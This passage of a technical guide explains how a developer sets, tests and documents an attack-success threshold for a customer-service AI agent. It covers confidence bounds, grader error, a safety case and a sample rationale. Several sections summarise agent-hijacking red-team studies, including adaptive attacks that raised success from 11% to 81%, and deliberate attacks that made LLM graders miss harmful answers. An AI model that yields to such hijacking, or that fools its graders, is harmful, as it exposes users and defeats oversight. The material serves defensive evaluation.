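The main argument for letting the developer set the threshold is that it knows the system. A regulator can't work out an attack success rate for every customer-service agent on the market. Regulators' numbers aren't always well founded either. Most of the regulators covered by *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly probability of one in a million, while a Swiss limit for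 fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times stricter.

In the EU, developers currently have to choose the threshold themselves. The AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no specific method for calculating risk in any of the Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says that regulators should in principle set the tolerated risk through a democratic process. Until they do, it reasonably proposes that developers state and document their own, since otherwise their choice of protective measures sets it implicitly.

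Much of the dispute goes away if the two sides set different numbers. Choosing the tolerated harm is a value judgement, while deriving the attack success rate from it is an engineering calculation. If the laptop company pays for every stolen delivery itself, it can set both. If its customers bear the loss, someone who represents them should set the tolerated harm, because the company's own tolerance is not relevant. The company can then derive the rate, and an assessor can check the derivation.

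### When no number is defensible

Sometimes the inputs are too uncertain to calculate a single limit. If the laptop company can only estimate that it will face between 100 and 100,000 attack sessions a year, the limit lies somewhere between 5% and 0.005%, and picking a value from the middle would be a guess. While risk estimates are this unreliable, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using thresholds to inform decisions, not to determine them. For example, exceeding a threshold could require the company to tell its board or run further tests.

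Other harms are hard to quantify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions risks to fundamental rights, and describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty. A developer who puts a price on wrongful discrimination to fill in the formula will end up having to justify that price instead of the system.

A percentage threshold is also unsuitable when a single successful attack would be intolerable. In their survey, Qi and colleagues report that, as a rule of thumb for safety-critical agents, many teams tolerate catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios. They give no derivation for this figure, and their template for release decisions leaves the limit on attack success blank. If 0.1% of real attacks caused a catastrophe, 10,000 attacks would cause about ten. Qi and colleagues recommend a tolerance of nearly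 zero for violations of hard rules, such as using a tool without permission.

In these cases a qualitative criterion is better, provided that an assessor can check it. "The risk of data theft is low" is too vague, because two assessors could disagree about whether it is met. An assessor can verify "the agent has no access to payment details" or "no single hijacked session can redirect a delivery worth more than €2,000 without a person's approval" by inspecting the permissions and trying to break the rule. Criteria like the last one can also make a number defensible again, because the company then knows the most a successful attack can cost and has one less input to guess.

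## Testing enough to show that a threshold is met

A measured rate below the threshold isn't enough to show that a system meets it. At the yard's gate, 6 of 200 disguised vans got through, which is 3% against a threshold of 5%. But a gate that lets in 5.8% of disguised vans in the long run would still let in 6 or fewer in about one test out of twenty, so the test can't rule out a true rate above the threshold. Ruling that out at the same confidence level would have required no more than 4 of the 200 vans getting through.

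### Confidence bounds

The 5.8% is the gate's *95% upper confidence bound*. If the true rate were any higher, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The assessor passes the system only if this bound, rather than the measured rate, is at or below the threshold.

The bound is easiest to calculate when no attack succeeds. If each trial succeeds with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

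upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). The bound is about 3% after a hundred such trials and about 0.3% after a thousand, but it never reaches zero.

A test with 95% confidence passes a system that exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that 95% of the systems that pass are within the limit. If a supplier submits 100 versions that all exceed the limit, up to 5 will pass on average, and all of those passes will be wrong.

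### How many trials a limit takes

| Limit | Trials needed with no success | Trials needed if one success is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,486 |

To show that it meets its limit of 0.5%, which it derived from the losses it can tolerate, the laptop company needs 598 attack sessions with no successful attack. If it expects ten times as many attacks, the limit falls to 0.05% and the test grows to 5,990 sessions. At half an hour per session, that takes about 3,000 hours instead of 300. Requiring staff to approve expensive redirections restricts the damage an attack can do, which raised the limit to 5% and reduced the test to 59 sessions.

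The confidence level also affects how much testing is needed. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest a stricter level for particularly critical requirements. At 99% confidence, the company would need 919 clean sessions to show that it meets its 0.5% limit.

These numbers come from the binomial distribution, which applies when every trial either succeeds or fails. Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl use, gives much looser bounds for rare events and would require about 60,000 clean sessions to show that the 0.5% limit is met. A developer who only counts successes should use the binomial bound.

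### Wrong passes and wrong failures

Many pass rules don't account for chance. China's standard for generative AI, for example, requires 90% of sampled outputs to be acceptable, and an assessor who judges 1,000 outputs will pass a system if 900 are acceptable. A system whose true rate is 89% should fail, but it would pass about one time in six.

The remedy is to require the confidence bound to clear the threshold. If the share of acceptable outputs has to be high, the lower bound is the one that counts, and the system needs 916 acceptable outputs out of 1,000. A system with a true rate of 89% then passes less than 1% of the time. But the stricter rule also fails more good systems. A system with a true rate of 91% passes about 27% of the time, compared with about 88% under the old rule. At a true rate of 93%, it passes about 96% of the time under the new rule.

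A larger sample makes a system that exceeds the threshold more likely to pass the test. In an example from Schweighofer and colleagues, a classifier has to be right in more than 90% of cases. With 94 correct answers out of 100, it fails the test, because a classifier with an accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. With 188 out of 200, also 94%, that chance falls to 3.2% and the classifier passes.

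The laptop company faces the same choice with its agent. Both tests below limit wrong passes to 5%, but the longer one is much less likely to fail a good system.

| True attack success rate | Chance of passing: no success in 598 sessions | Chance of passing: up to 3 successes in 1,549 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.25% | 22% | 46% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% |

An agent with a true rate of 0.1% is five times as secure as the company requires, yet it fails the shorter test almost half the time. Calculating these chances beforehand is called *power analysis*. The developer can use it to choose a test that the system has a realistic chance of passing.

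The company then has to keep to the test it chose. Suppose it plans 598 sessions, sees one success, and extends the test to 947 sessions because the table allows one success in that many. An agent exactly at the limit can now pass at either point, which raises its chance of wrongly passing from 5% to 7.6%.

Official guidance supports this approach but doesn't extend it to attack testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors instead of treating scores as absolute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends balancing statistical power against cost when choosing the number of test items and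 trials. It explicitly leaves out adversarial testing, so a developer who cites it to justify an attack test should explain why the same statistics apply.

### Repeated attempts

The risk grows if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt, and showing a rate that low takes roughly 5,800 test attempts with no successes.

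Reports don't always state how many attempts each attack was allowed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method got 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the second got only one response, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

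Real attempts are often not independent, as NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows. The researchers tried to make an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. With an independent 57% chance per attempt, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on every task. Some tasks must have been far harder than the average suggests.

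An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that each of 100 attacks works 1% of the time, or that one always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who tries each attack once has a 63% chance of at least one success in the first case and is certain to succeed in the second.

The developer can avoid assuming that attempts are independent by testing whole campaigns. If it runs 59 campaigns of 100 attempts each and none succeeds, the success rate per campaign is below 5% with 95% confidence. That takes 5,900 attempts, about as many as the per-attempt calculation requires. Attempts within a campaign may depend on each other in any way, but the campaigns must be independent. The laptop company's limit is per session, so its testers should be able to send as many messages in a session as a real attacker could.

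### Grader error

All these calculations assume that the grader recognises every success. In large tests the grader is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship as

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

A grader's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it flags. A grader that misses 40% of successful attacks and raises no false alarms has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of zero, so when 5% of attacks succeed, the measured success rate is 3%.

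When successful attacks are rare, false alarms can matter more than misses. If the same grader also flags 2% of failed attacks as successful, an agent with a true attack success rate of 0.5% will appear to have a rate of 2.3%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the calculation to correct the result. For an attack success rate, the correction is

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

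The developer estimates the TPR and FPR from cases that people have labelled. The correction is sensitive to errors in those estimates, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the grader is weak. In the example above, if the grader's FPR is really 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate is about 1.4% instead of 0.5%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the pass mark for this uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 5%, and people label 1,000 sessions, 50 of which are successful attacks. The grader flags 45 of those 50 and 19 of the other 950, so its TPR is 0.9 and its FPR is 0.02. It then grades 10,000 further sessions. If the system were exactly at the limit, the grader would flag 6.4% of them on average (0.02 + 0.88 × 0.05). To allow for chance and for uncertainty about the grader, the system passes only if the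 grader flags less than about 5.5%, which corresponds to a corrected rate of 4.0%.

If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the system could pass with a corrected rate of up to 4.5%. With the 1,000 human labels alone, it could pass with up to 3.8%. The 10,000 extra sessions therefore add very little here, and labelling more cases by hand would help more. Feng and colleagues also find that a poor grader can make the test less powerful than one that uses the human labels alone.

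For a limit as low as 0.5%, the simplest approach is to have people check every session the grader flags. This removes the false alarms and leaves only the misses. If the grader catches 60% of successes, the company needs 998 sessions without a confirmed success instead of 598, and more if it is unsure about the 60%.

A grader that flags nothing may be unable to detect the problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which by the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in those conversations. The check failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the quality scores from the system's language-model grader. No correction can recover the true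 rate from a check that never detects the relevant failures. Including some known failures in the test would have shown that the check missed them.

The human-labelled cases also need to come from the system and the attacks in the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders can perform close to chance when the attacks, the model or the type of harm differ from those used to validate them. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), changing only the style of the answers made a grader miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones, and deliberate attacks on the graders made some of them miss every harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two systems with the same true rate of 50%. A grader judges both with 80% overall accuracy but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

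### When the formulas fail

*Similar prompts.* Suppose the laptop company builds 600 test sessions by rewording each of 60 attacks ten times. If none succeeds and the sessions are independent, the bound is 0.5%. If the ten versions of an attack always succeed or fail together, the company has only 60 independent trials, and the bound is 4.9%. The correct bound is probably between these two. A common correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 600 sessions are equivalent to about 109 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 2.7%. A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ, so the company would have to estimate it from an earlier test or assume the worst case, in which ρ is 1.

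NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* also distinguishes between a system's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is less certain because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Running the same 60 attacks more often would tell the company more about those 60, but an attacker could use a different one. NIST also recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of one question. In an attack test, this would distinguish an agent that occasionally falls for any attack from one that always falls for a particular attack.

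A confidence bound covers attacks drawn from the same source as the test set, but attackers can adapt and choose others. In NIST's hijacking tests, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After red-teamers developed new attacks for that particular model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that hadn't been used to develop it. More trials with the old attack would only have narrowed the interval around 11%. The developer should therefore let testers study the defence first, then freeze the attacks they develop and measure the success rate on fresh cases. The resulting bound applies to attacks those testers could devise in the time they had.

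Attacks that succeed against stronger systems are useful for testing other systems. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

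A test also misleads if the system has already seen the material, because in real use it will face new cases. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector whose developers divided 112,120 X-rays at random between training and validation. The images came from only 30,805 patients, so the same people appeared in both sets, and the model could recognise patients instead of the disease. Its performance dropped when the developers kept each patient's images in a single set. The laptop company would make the same mistake if it trained its agent to refuse 300 attacks and then tested it on rewordings of them.

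If a system is exactly at the limit on ten metrics, and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 40%. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend controlling this overall error rate, for example with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test is then allowed only a 0.5% chance of a wrong pass, so the laptop company needs 1,058 clean sessions instead of 598.

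A developer needs the correction to claim separately that each limit is met. The correction is unnecessary if the system must meet every limit to pass overall. A system that exceeds one or more limits can then pass only if it wrongly passes the test for each of them, and the chance of that is at most 5% even without the correction. Wrong failures are the greater danger under this rule. A good system with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests passes all ten only 35% of the time, so each test has to be large enough to make a wrong failure unlikely.

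Retesting requires a correction because the developer needs only one pass. If 20 versions of an agent are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An assessor who sees only the successful test can't tell whether others failed, and should ask how many tests came before it.

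## Writing the rationale for a threshold

A passed test shows that the laptop company's customer-service agent meets its limit of 0.5%, but not that the limit is sensible. The developer makes that argument in the *rationale*, a written account of why the indicator, the metric and the threshold suit the system. An assessor who has never spoken to the developer should be able to look up every figure in it and repeat every calculation. A usable rationale has ten parts.

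| Part | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | Which version of the system stays on which side of which number, and in what use |
| Threat model | What the attackers want, know and can do, and which attackers the claim leaves out |
| Reason for the metric | Why this quantity follows the harm, and what counts as an attempt and as a success |
| Derivation | Each step from the tolerated harm to the threshold |
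| Sources of the inputs | Where each figure comes from, and how far off it could be |
| Test design | The sample size, the pass mark and the attack method, all fixed before the test |
| Uncertainty | The confidence bound and the assumptions behind it |
| Rejected alternatives | Other thresholds and protective measures, and the reason for not choosing them |
| Residual risk | The harm to expect from a system that passes, and who accepted it |
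| Void conditions | The changes after which nobody should rely on the claim |

Including the rejected alternatives helps an assessor spot a threshold chosen for convenience. If four methods give four different limits and the developer reports only the one its system passes, the developer may have worked backwards from the test result.

### Where these demands come from

The Fraunhofer catalogue makes the clearest demand for thresholds specific to the application. Poretschkin and colleagues set no universal thresholds because the quality criteria for an AI application depend heavily on its context. Software that analyses job applications, for example, has different requirements from an image recogniser that checks car bodies. The developer therefore chooses a *target interval*, the range of acceptable values, for each metric and has to justify it for the application in question. The developer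 has to fix these criteria before documenting the protective measures and judging the result.

A threshold can set both a minimum and a maximum. The laptop company could require its agent to refuse between 1% and 4% of all requests to redirect a delivery. A rate above 4% would annoy genuine customers, while a rate near zero would be a sign that the agent had stopped checking.

Common Criteria requires the developer's security document to trace requirements back to threats through two rationales. One links each threat to the security objectives that counter it, and the other links each objective for the product to specific requirements. Every threat needs an objective, and an objective that addresses no threat, policy or assumption doesn't belong in the document. For the agent, the threat might be that an outsider redirects a delivery. The objective would then be that only the account holder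 can change an address, and the requirement would be that the redirection tool rejects orders from any other account.

The scheme is much less strict about how thoroughly to test. The developer has to explain the choice, but the evaluation methodology accepts any coherent explanation that doesn't obviously contradict the rest of the document. It would be a contradiction, for example, to list very capable attackers and then choose a test that imitates weak ones. A developer who applied this rule to an attack success rate could defend almost any number.

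The EU AI Act divides this requirement between Annex IV and Article 9. Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, requires a description of "the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system", the assumptions behind key design choices, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A developer could meet the metrics requirement by explaining why it measures attack success per session, without defending the 0.5%. Article 9, on risk management, requires developers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. Annex IV also requires a description of the risk management system, so the defence of the threshold fits in that description. An agent that answers questions about laptop orders isn't a high-risk system, so the company would write all this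 voluntarily.

For the largest models, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) goes furthest in requiring developers to justify accepting risk. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter define measurable tiers of risk, or other criteria where tiers don't fit, and justify how these criteria ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also add a safety margin to account for the limits of their tests. When they release a model, they report why they consider the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Any developer can adopt this last requirement, because the conditions take only a few lines to write and help the assessor decide when to reassess the model.

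### What practitioners expect

These texts come from lawmakers and standards writers. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what researchers and practitioners think an audit needs. It condenses 74 papers, selected from 2,890 records, into 43 requirements for robustness audits. A group of 128 practitioners then rated each requirement from 1 to 5. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were a 4 or a 5, and no requirement fell below 71% agreement.

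Seven of the requirements bear on the choice of a limit or on its justification.

| Requirement | What the audit or its organisers should do | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised metrics | State what the test measures, how, under which conditions, and what result is acceptable | 82.8% |
| Actionable guidance | Give practitioners practical help with choosing tests, thresholds and evidence | 75.8% |
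| Early involvement | Consult experts while the acceptance criteria are still open | 81.3% |
| Scope | Define the claim, the system boundary, the disturbances and the assumptions, and justify exclusions | 81.3% |
| Documentation and risk report | Report the evidence, the limitations and the residual risks | 86.7% |
| Adaptation to the domain | Fit the acceptance criteria to the application and its risks | 85.9% |
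| Configurable tools | State which settings the tester used, including acceptance criteria, and why | 83.6% |

The first and the sixth seem to conflict, since one favours the same acceptance rules for similar claims and the other favours rules tailored to each application. Owotogbe and colleagues resolve this by advising standards bodies to specify how to substantiate a robustness claim, leave the threshold to the application, and require the developer to justify the choice. The Fraunhofer catalogue takes a similar position.

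None of the 43 requirements specifically calls for deriving a threshold from the harm. The closest is the requirement on tools, which makes testers explain why they changed a default setting. An auditor could therefore meet every requirement and still report 0.5% as the acceptable rate without giving a reason.

The survey is also weaker evidence than its percentages suggest. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. Only a third had ever taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that desirable-sounding statements may attract favourable ratings, and it is easy to agree that documentation is good. More importantly, nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit, so it is unknown whether they improve audits or lead two auditors to the same conclusion.

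The written comments are more useful than the ratings. One respondent wanted explicit "out-of-scope" boundaries, and others asked for clearer thresholds and assumptions. Another warned against overburdening low-risk systems, which is a good reason to keep a rationale to a page when the worst loss is a few laptops. Two respondents noticed that the list omitted components from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement that the audit state how limited access to such components restricts its conclusion. This matters for any company that builds an agent on a model it has bought, because the supplier could change the model without the company seeing what changed.

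### The safety case

A rationale can have all ten parts and still have a gap in its reasoning. Engineers in other industries look for such gaps with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Operators of British offshore platforms have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. The author starts with the main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and keeps dividing those until evidence directly supports each one. Many authors draw the result as a tree.

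For the laptop company, a first attempt might look like this:

- *Main claim:* hijacked sessions cost the company no more than €100,000 a year on average.
  - *A:* attackers start no more than 1,000 sessions a year. Evidence: the fraud log.
  - *B:* a successful session costs €20,000 on average. Evidence: the invoices for stolen deliveries.
  - *C:* no more than 0.5% of attack sessions succeed. Evidence: the test report.

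To check a step, the author assumes that everything below a claim is true and asks whether the claim could still be false. A, B and C together do establish the main claim. But the test report doesn't establish C, because it covers the testers' attacks on a test copy, while C is about real attackers and the live agent. Two claims are missing:

- *C1:* the testers' attacks succeed at least as often as real ones.
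- *C2:* the live agent behaves like the copy in the test.

The company can support C2 by comparing the file hashes of both versions and confirming that both use the same model. It has no evidence for C1, so it could either hire better testers and give them more information about the agent than a real attacker would have, or narrow the claim to attackers no more skilled than its testers. An ordinary report that described the test and then concluded "the agent therefore meets the limit" would have hidden this problem, because readers tend to fill in the missing step.

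A tidy tree can still rest on false evidence, and an author who is already convinced will find evidence for every branch. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, partly because those involved already assumed that a type with a long service record was safe. Authors can guard against this by writing next to each claim what would show it to be false. For A, that would be a month with more than 100 attack sessions.

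### What a regulator's form looks like

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) shows what a regulator might ask for. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can order online services to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. In May 2026 it published an example of the application form and questions that an auditor might ask. Both are illustrative, but detailed enough for a developer in another field to copy.

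The form covers much of what a claim and its scope should include: the technology's purpose, the exact offences it can detect, the types of data it handles, the other software it depends on, and whether a person reviews its decisions. A developer applying again must list the significant changes since the last accreditation. A sufficiently senior person must sign the form, which makes it harder to blame a junior engineer later for a careless answer.

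The audit questions then require evidence, and each answer earns 0, 1 or 5 points. The first question covers overall performance and how the developer used the results to decide that the technology was suitable for use. The answer must include the false positive rate, the share of harmless content that the technology wrongly flags. Some figures from limited data earn 1 point. Earning 5 points requires independently verified results from large and varied tests, with the mean and variance of every relevant metric, a breakdown of the false positives, and detailed documentation of the decision to deploy. Another question covers confidence scores, and the expected evidence includes how the developer set the cut-off for flagging content and weighed wrongly flagged content against missed content.

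The large gap between 1 and 5 points is sensible because many mediocre documents can't add up to a pass. Ofcom's draft standards required at least 80 out of 100 for performance metrics, 40 for every other objective, and 60 overall and for each of four broader principles. The annex that sets these marks gives no reason for them. The British government published the final version in September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

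The draft marks would let a developer pass the objective on threats with no evidence on advanced adversarial attacks. The objective has three illustrative questions, one of which concerns these attacks. A developer with 0 points on that question, and 5 points and 1 point on the other two, would score 6 out of 15, or exactly 40 out of 100, which is enough for the objective. The developer would still need 60 for robustness as a whole, but that principle has 17 other questions, on matters such as backups and network speed. A separate minimum for the question on attacks would stop a developer from passing without that evidence.

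The draft also sets no maximum false positive rate, which is defensible because the tolerable rate depends on the service. A rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 10,000 posts a day on a service with 10 million harmless posts a day, but only 10 on a service with 10,000. Without a maximum, however, accreditation mainly certifies the quality of the evidence. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom also decided against mandatory independent testing, so the auditor depends heavily on what the developer provides.

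### A specimen

The laptop company's rationale could fit on one page:

> *Claim.* Version 4.2 of our customer-service agent, with its current model, instructions and tools, lets attackers redirect a delivery in no more than 0.5% of attack sessions. *Threat model.* The attacker is an outsider who wants to steal laptops, has a business account and can send any number of messages. This attacker has read published research on attacking agents but can't see our agent's instructions. We leave out dishonest employees and couriers, whom the fraud team covers separately. *Reason for the metric.* We count sessions because the agent can redirect only one delivery per session, however many messages the attacker sends. An attack succeeds if the delivery address changes without the account holder's consent. *Derivation.* €100,000 tolerated annual loss ÷ (1,000 attack sessions a year × €20,000 per success)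 = 0.5%. *Sources of the inputs.* The board set the tolerated loss on 2 March 2026. It covers only stolen deliveries, and we bear all such losses. Our telephone staff recorded 1,000 fraud attempts in 2025, and we expect a similar number against the agent (plausible range 500 to 10,000). The 8 deliveries stolen that year were worth €20,000 on average (plausible range €10,000 to €40,000). *Test design.* Before the test, we fixed the sample at 1,549 sessions and the pass mark at no more than 3 successful attacks, so that an agent above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. Four outside testers studied the agent and its instructions for three weeks, then wrote a different attack for each session. A script compared the delivery addresses before and after. One attack succeeded. *Uncertainty.* The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.31%, if the sessions are independent and real attackers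 are no better than our testers. The number of attack sessions is our least certain input. At a success rate of 0.31%, losses would exceed the tolerated amount if there were more than about 1,600 attack sessions a year. *Rejected alternatives.* A limit of 2%, taken from a published defence, would allow losses of €400,000 a year. A limit of 0.8%, the share of fraud attempts that succeeded against our telephone staff, would allow €160,000. When a session cost the attacker €20, attacks would have stayed profitable down to a success rate of 0.2%. We introduced a check on new accounts, which raises the attacker's cost to about €50 and the break-even rate to 0.5%. *Residual risk.* At a success rate of exactly 0.5%, losses average €100,000 a year but exceed that amount in about 38% of years. The finance director accepted this risk and holds a reserve of €200,000. *Void conditions.* This rationale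 becomes void if the model, instructions or tools change, if we learn of more than 1,000 attack sessions in twelve months, if the average loss per stolen delivery exceeds €20,000, or if someone publishes an attack that works on the agent.

An assessor could still raise three objections. The number of telephone fraud attempts is a doubtful guide to the number of automated attacks. The €50 figure has no source, although the choice of 0.5% over 0.2% depends on it. And the agent's model comes from a supplier, so the company needs a way to find out when the model has changed. The assessor can raise these objections because the specimen states the assumptions behind them.

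### The same number without reasons

A weaker rationale for the same agent might read:

> Our agent has an attack success rate of less than 0.5%. This is in line with the industry standard and reflects our security team's expert judgement. Extensive testing has confirmed the result, and the residual risk is low.

The 0.5% may well be right, but an assessor could check almost nothing else in these sentences:

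- *The unit.* If the rate is per message, an attacker who sends 20 messages could succeed in almost 10% of sessions.
- *The industry standard.* The text names no standard, so the assessor can't find out whether one exists or whether it concerns agents that can redirect deliveries.
- *The expert judgement.* Nobody knows who the experts were, what question they answered, or whether they gave their opinion before or after seeing the test results.
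- *The testing.* "Extensive" could mean 60 sessions or 6,000. Sixty sessions without a success would support a limit of about 5%, ten times the one claimed.
- *The residual risk.* "Low" could mean €1,000 a year or €1 million, and the text doesn't say who would pay.

Expert judgement can be a useful source. Before the agent has been in use for a year, someone has to estimate how many attacks to expect, and an experienced fraud investigator will probably do it better than a formula. The company can make the estimate checkable by recording the investigator's name and experience, the question asked, the best guess with a range, and the reasoning. A second investigator can then answer the same question independently.

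The specimen lets an assessor update the limit when circumstances change. Suppose the company starts selling more expensive laptops and the average value of a stolen delivery doubles to €40,000. Using the specimen, an assessor can halve the limit to 0.25% and see that the test, with its upper bound of 0.31%, no longer supports the claim. The weak version has no calculation to update, so the company could keep citing 0.5% while its expected losses doubled.

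## Checking the rationale and reassessing after changes

An assessor checking the laptop company's one-page rationale has to judge whether the evidence supports its claim that attackers redirect a delivery in no more than 0.5% of attack sessions. The assessor cannot tell from the page alone whether the figure is true, and so has to compare the page with the live agent, the company's records and the results of new attacks.

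### The assessor's procedure

The assessor first checks the scope of the claim, which covers version 4.2 with its current model, instructions and tools. This involves listing every tool the live agent can call and comparing the agent's files with those of the tested copy. If the live agent gained a refund tool last month, for example, the claim is void under the rationale's own conditions. The threshold is probably wrong too, because the €100,000 of tolerated loss now has to cover fraudulent refunds. The assessor also checks the exclusions by asking the fraud team whether it knows that the rationale leaves dishonest employees and couriers to it.

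The next step is to trace each number to its source. The €100,000 should appear in the minutes of the board meeting on 2 March, and the invoices for the eight stolen deliveries should add up to €160,000. The date of the test plan matters most, because if somebody wrote down the sample size and pass mark after seeing some results, the chance of a wrong pass may be far higher than 5%. Software can do part of this work. In one of Paul and Nandy's case studies, it found the same problems as a manual audit in a quarter of the time.

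The assessor then varies the uncertain inputs, both one at a time and together. With the best estimates of 1,000 attack sessions a year and €20,000 per successful attack, an agent at the test's upper bound of 0.31% would cost the company €62,000 a year. If either estimate were 30% higher, the loss would be about €81,000, still within the tolerated amount. If both were 30% higher, it would be about €105,000, which exceeds that amount. The rationale gives a range for each input but never combines them, so a reader could easily miss how small an increase in both is enough to exceed the limit.

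Rerunning a sample of the test is a good way to find out whether the logs are genuine, but a poor way to find a few hidden successes. The company recorded one success in 1,549 sessions, with a pass mark of three. If it had wrongly recorded three more successes as failures, the agent should have failed. A random sample of 100 sessions would include at least one of those three only about 18% of the time. The assessor should therefore run the script that compares delivery addresses over all 1,549 logs, which costs almost nothing, and repeat 100 of the attacks to see whether the agent behaves as the logs describe. (An attack that failed in the original test may succeed this time by chance, so one different result doesn't prove that a log is false.)

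The assessor also needs attacks that the developer didn't choose. Suppose the assessor's own testers run 200 new sessions and 4 succeed. If the true rate against these attacks were 0.5%, four or more successes would occur only about 2% of the time. The original testers were probably weaker than the new ones, which undermines the assumption that real attackers are no better than the original testers. If none of the 200 sessions succeeds, the upper bound on the true rate is still about 1.5%, three times the limit. A small outside test can therefore refute the claim but can't confirm it without the developer's larger test.

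Finally, the assessor records what nobody could check. For the laptop company, part of the record might look like this:

| Item in the rationale | What the assessor found | Entry in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated loss of €100,000 | The board minutes give the same figure | Confirmed |
| 1,000 attack sessions a year | The log shows 1,000 telephone attempts, but no automated ones | Source confirmed, relevance doubtful |
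| Cost to the attacker of €50 per session | No source | Unsupported |
| The live model is the tested model | The supplier doesn't disclose changes | Not checked |

Without the last entry, a customer would probably assume that the assessor had checked the model and found nothing wrong.

### Document checks and technical tests

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes catalogues that help assessors decide what to examine. Its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets a security baseline for AI services in the cloud and extends C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. For example, C5 requires providers to manage risks systematically, and AIC4 adds that they must consider attacks specific to AI, including those that extract data from a model.

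An AIC4 report could help the laptop company if it rents its model from a cloud provider, because the company can't inspect the provider's safeguards itself. Under AIC4, the provider must analyse the possible effects of a lack of robustness, take measures against them, and tell customers how robust the service is and what the limits of that robustness are. The customer must decide whether this is enough. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, a page of questions and answers about AIC4, warns that having a report doesn't mean a service is robust enough for a given application. It also says that how far robustness can be audited is an open question.

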